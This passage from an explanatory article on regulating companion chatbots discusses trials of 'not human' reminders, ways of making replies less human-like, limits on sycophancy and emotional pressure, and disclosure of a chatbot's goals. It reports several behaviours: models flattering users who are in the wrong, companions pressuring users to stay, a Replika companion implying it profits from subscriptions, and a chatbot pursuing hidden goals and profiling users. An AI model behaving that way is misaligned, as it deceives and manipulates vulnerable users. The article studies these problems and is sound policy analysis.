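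A proper trial would randomly assign new users of a companion app to one of four versions. One would give only the opening notice. The others would add periodic messages saying that the companion is not human, that it is time for a break, or both. Comparing them would show whether any benefit comes from the reminder's content or from the interruption. Researchers would measure users' attachment, loneliness and time on the app over several months. They would need about 400 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions.

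Even that trial would be far too small to rule out a rare disaster. If none of 1,000 people who received reminders had a serious crisis, then by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 people on a service with a million users. Laestadius told Kokal that the companies hold most of the relevant data, and that it would be hard to get ethical approval to experiment on people in crisis. She would like the companies to give researchers access and commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are. Lawmakers could require this when they mandate reminders, or phase the reminders in so that researchers can compare users who have them with users who don't yet.

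### Making chatbots less human-like

If telling people that a chatbot is a machine does not weaken its influence, a law could regulate how the chatbot behaves. Claypool argued in 2023 that companies could reduce the human-like qualities that mislead users, much as they already work to reduce abusive content. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to do this. The list is based on 20 earlier papers and a study that asked 350 Americans to rewrite short replies from language models to make the replies seem less human.

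Two people assessed each reply, and at least one of them found human-like behaviour in about 80 per cent of the replies. The most common kinds were apparent feelings or opinions, which at least one assessor noticed in 46 per cent of replies, and social skills, in 42 per cent. Because the assessors were asked to look for human-like wording, these figures probably overstate how often ordinary users notice it.

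The possible changes to a chatbot's wording range from removing "I" to dropping claims of memory, sympathy or physical experience. Even a short reply such as "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" may need several, because a developer would have to remove the pronoun, the claim to understand and the personal question. Stating that the system is not human is only one of these changes and leaves the rest of the wording as it was, so "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" still uses "I".

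The inventory lists changes developers could make, but it does not show which of them would protect users. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's replies, only five had tested whether the changes made the system seem less human. Even if they do, they may not reduce dependence, since in the experiments on sycophantic advice, a machine-like style did not make the advice any less influential. Plainer language seems more likely to reduce attachment to a companion than to reduce the influence of bad advice.

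Social cues in healthcare chatbots improved people's psychological outcomes in Qin's meta-analysis, so a law that removed these cues might reduce that benefit. Many users of companion apps also want the warmth and would resent its removal. A narrower law could allow a friendly tone but forbid false claims, such as a companion saying that it had a childhood or would suffer if the user left. Lawmakers would still have to make an exception for fiction that the user has asked for.

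### Limits on flattery and emotional pressure

Requiring chatbots to be less sycophantic would address bad advice more directly. A regulator could give models a set of disputes and count how often they side with a user who most people think is wrong, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues did with posts from Reddit. But a forum's verdict is not always right, and a model could pass such a test by criticising everyone. That would be cruel to people who have done nothing wrong, and might drive away some who need support.

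A company that acts alone may lose users to a more flattering competitor, which is an argument for a rule that covers all companies. But nobody has yet shown that models trained to follow such a rule would leave people with better judgement in real disputes.

Rules on emotional pressure would forbid tactics such as making users feel guilty for leaving. California's earlier draft and China's draft both took this approach. Such rules do not depend on users noticing a message or remembering a fact, and regulators can check compliance by reading what a chatbot writes when someone tries to end a conversation. It is difficult, however, to decide where pressure begins. California's phrase about "encouraging increased engagement" could cover a companion that begs a lonely user to stay, but also one that asks how her job interview went. Users would lose little if begging were banned, but a ban on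 such questions would remove much of what they value. Narrow rules about leaving, paying and unpredictable rewards would be easier to enforce, though companies could look for tactics that the rules don't cover.

### Disclosing the strategy and who benefits

Disclosure can also tell people something they don't already know. The European Commission expects an AI agent that deals with people to disclose the person on whose behalf it acts, as well as the fact that it is artificial. This tells someone negotiating with the agent whose interests it may be serving. A similar disclosure would suit companion chatbots. Unlike "This is an AI", the statement "The company earns money if you subscribe" would correct the false impression, which a Replika companion gave von Schenk and colleagues, that the companion itself benefits.

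Campos-Castillo points out that companion apps lack the legal confidentiality protections that apply to therapists. A user who thinks a machine cannot gossip may not have considered that a company stores what she tells it. A notice about this would give her a reason to be careful, but it might also stop her from seeking help she needs.

Disclosing a chatbot's strategy goes further than disclosing that it is not human. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, this halved the influence of a campaign's chatbot. Yun and colleagues disclosed the strategy of a companion chatbot called Day, which had a goal for each conversation that participants did not know about. Sometimes Day pursued a subject in depth, for instance by asking more about how something had made the person feel, and some participants felt pushed. At other times it said it was bored and changed the subject, which participants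 saw as the AI deliberately taking over. After a month of chatting, the researchers interviewed participants and gradually showed them Day's instructions, its goals and the profiles it had built of them.

The disclosure made some participants feel more in control. Others felt disenchanted, which the researchers compare to seeing a puppet's strings. Participants already knew that Day was an AI, so learning its goal affected them in a way that the label had not. The study had 22 participants and no comparison group, and the disclosure came at the end, so it cannot show whether knowing Day's goal earlier would have reduced its influence. Participants may also have given more dramatic accounts because an interviewer had just revealed a secret.

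Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent" design, in which users see a chatbot's goals only if they ask. This preserves the illusion for people who want it, but leaves those who never think to ask uninformed. A compromise would be to show a short statement automatically whenever the chatbot has a goal, such as selling the user something or keeping her online, that may conflict with her own, and to provide the rest on request.

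Companies may object that their chatbots' instructions are commercially valuable, and full instructions are often too long for anyone to read. Publishing them can also fail to reveal the behaviour that matters. A campaign has to tell its chatbot which policy to support, so the instructions would show this. But a language model can become sycophantic through training, without any instruction to flatter, and its published instructions would then look harmless. To warn users, a company would have to test the model and disclose the results, such as how often it sides with people who are in the wrong.
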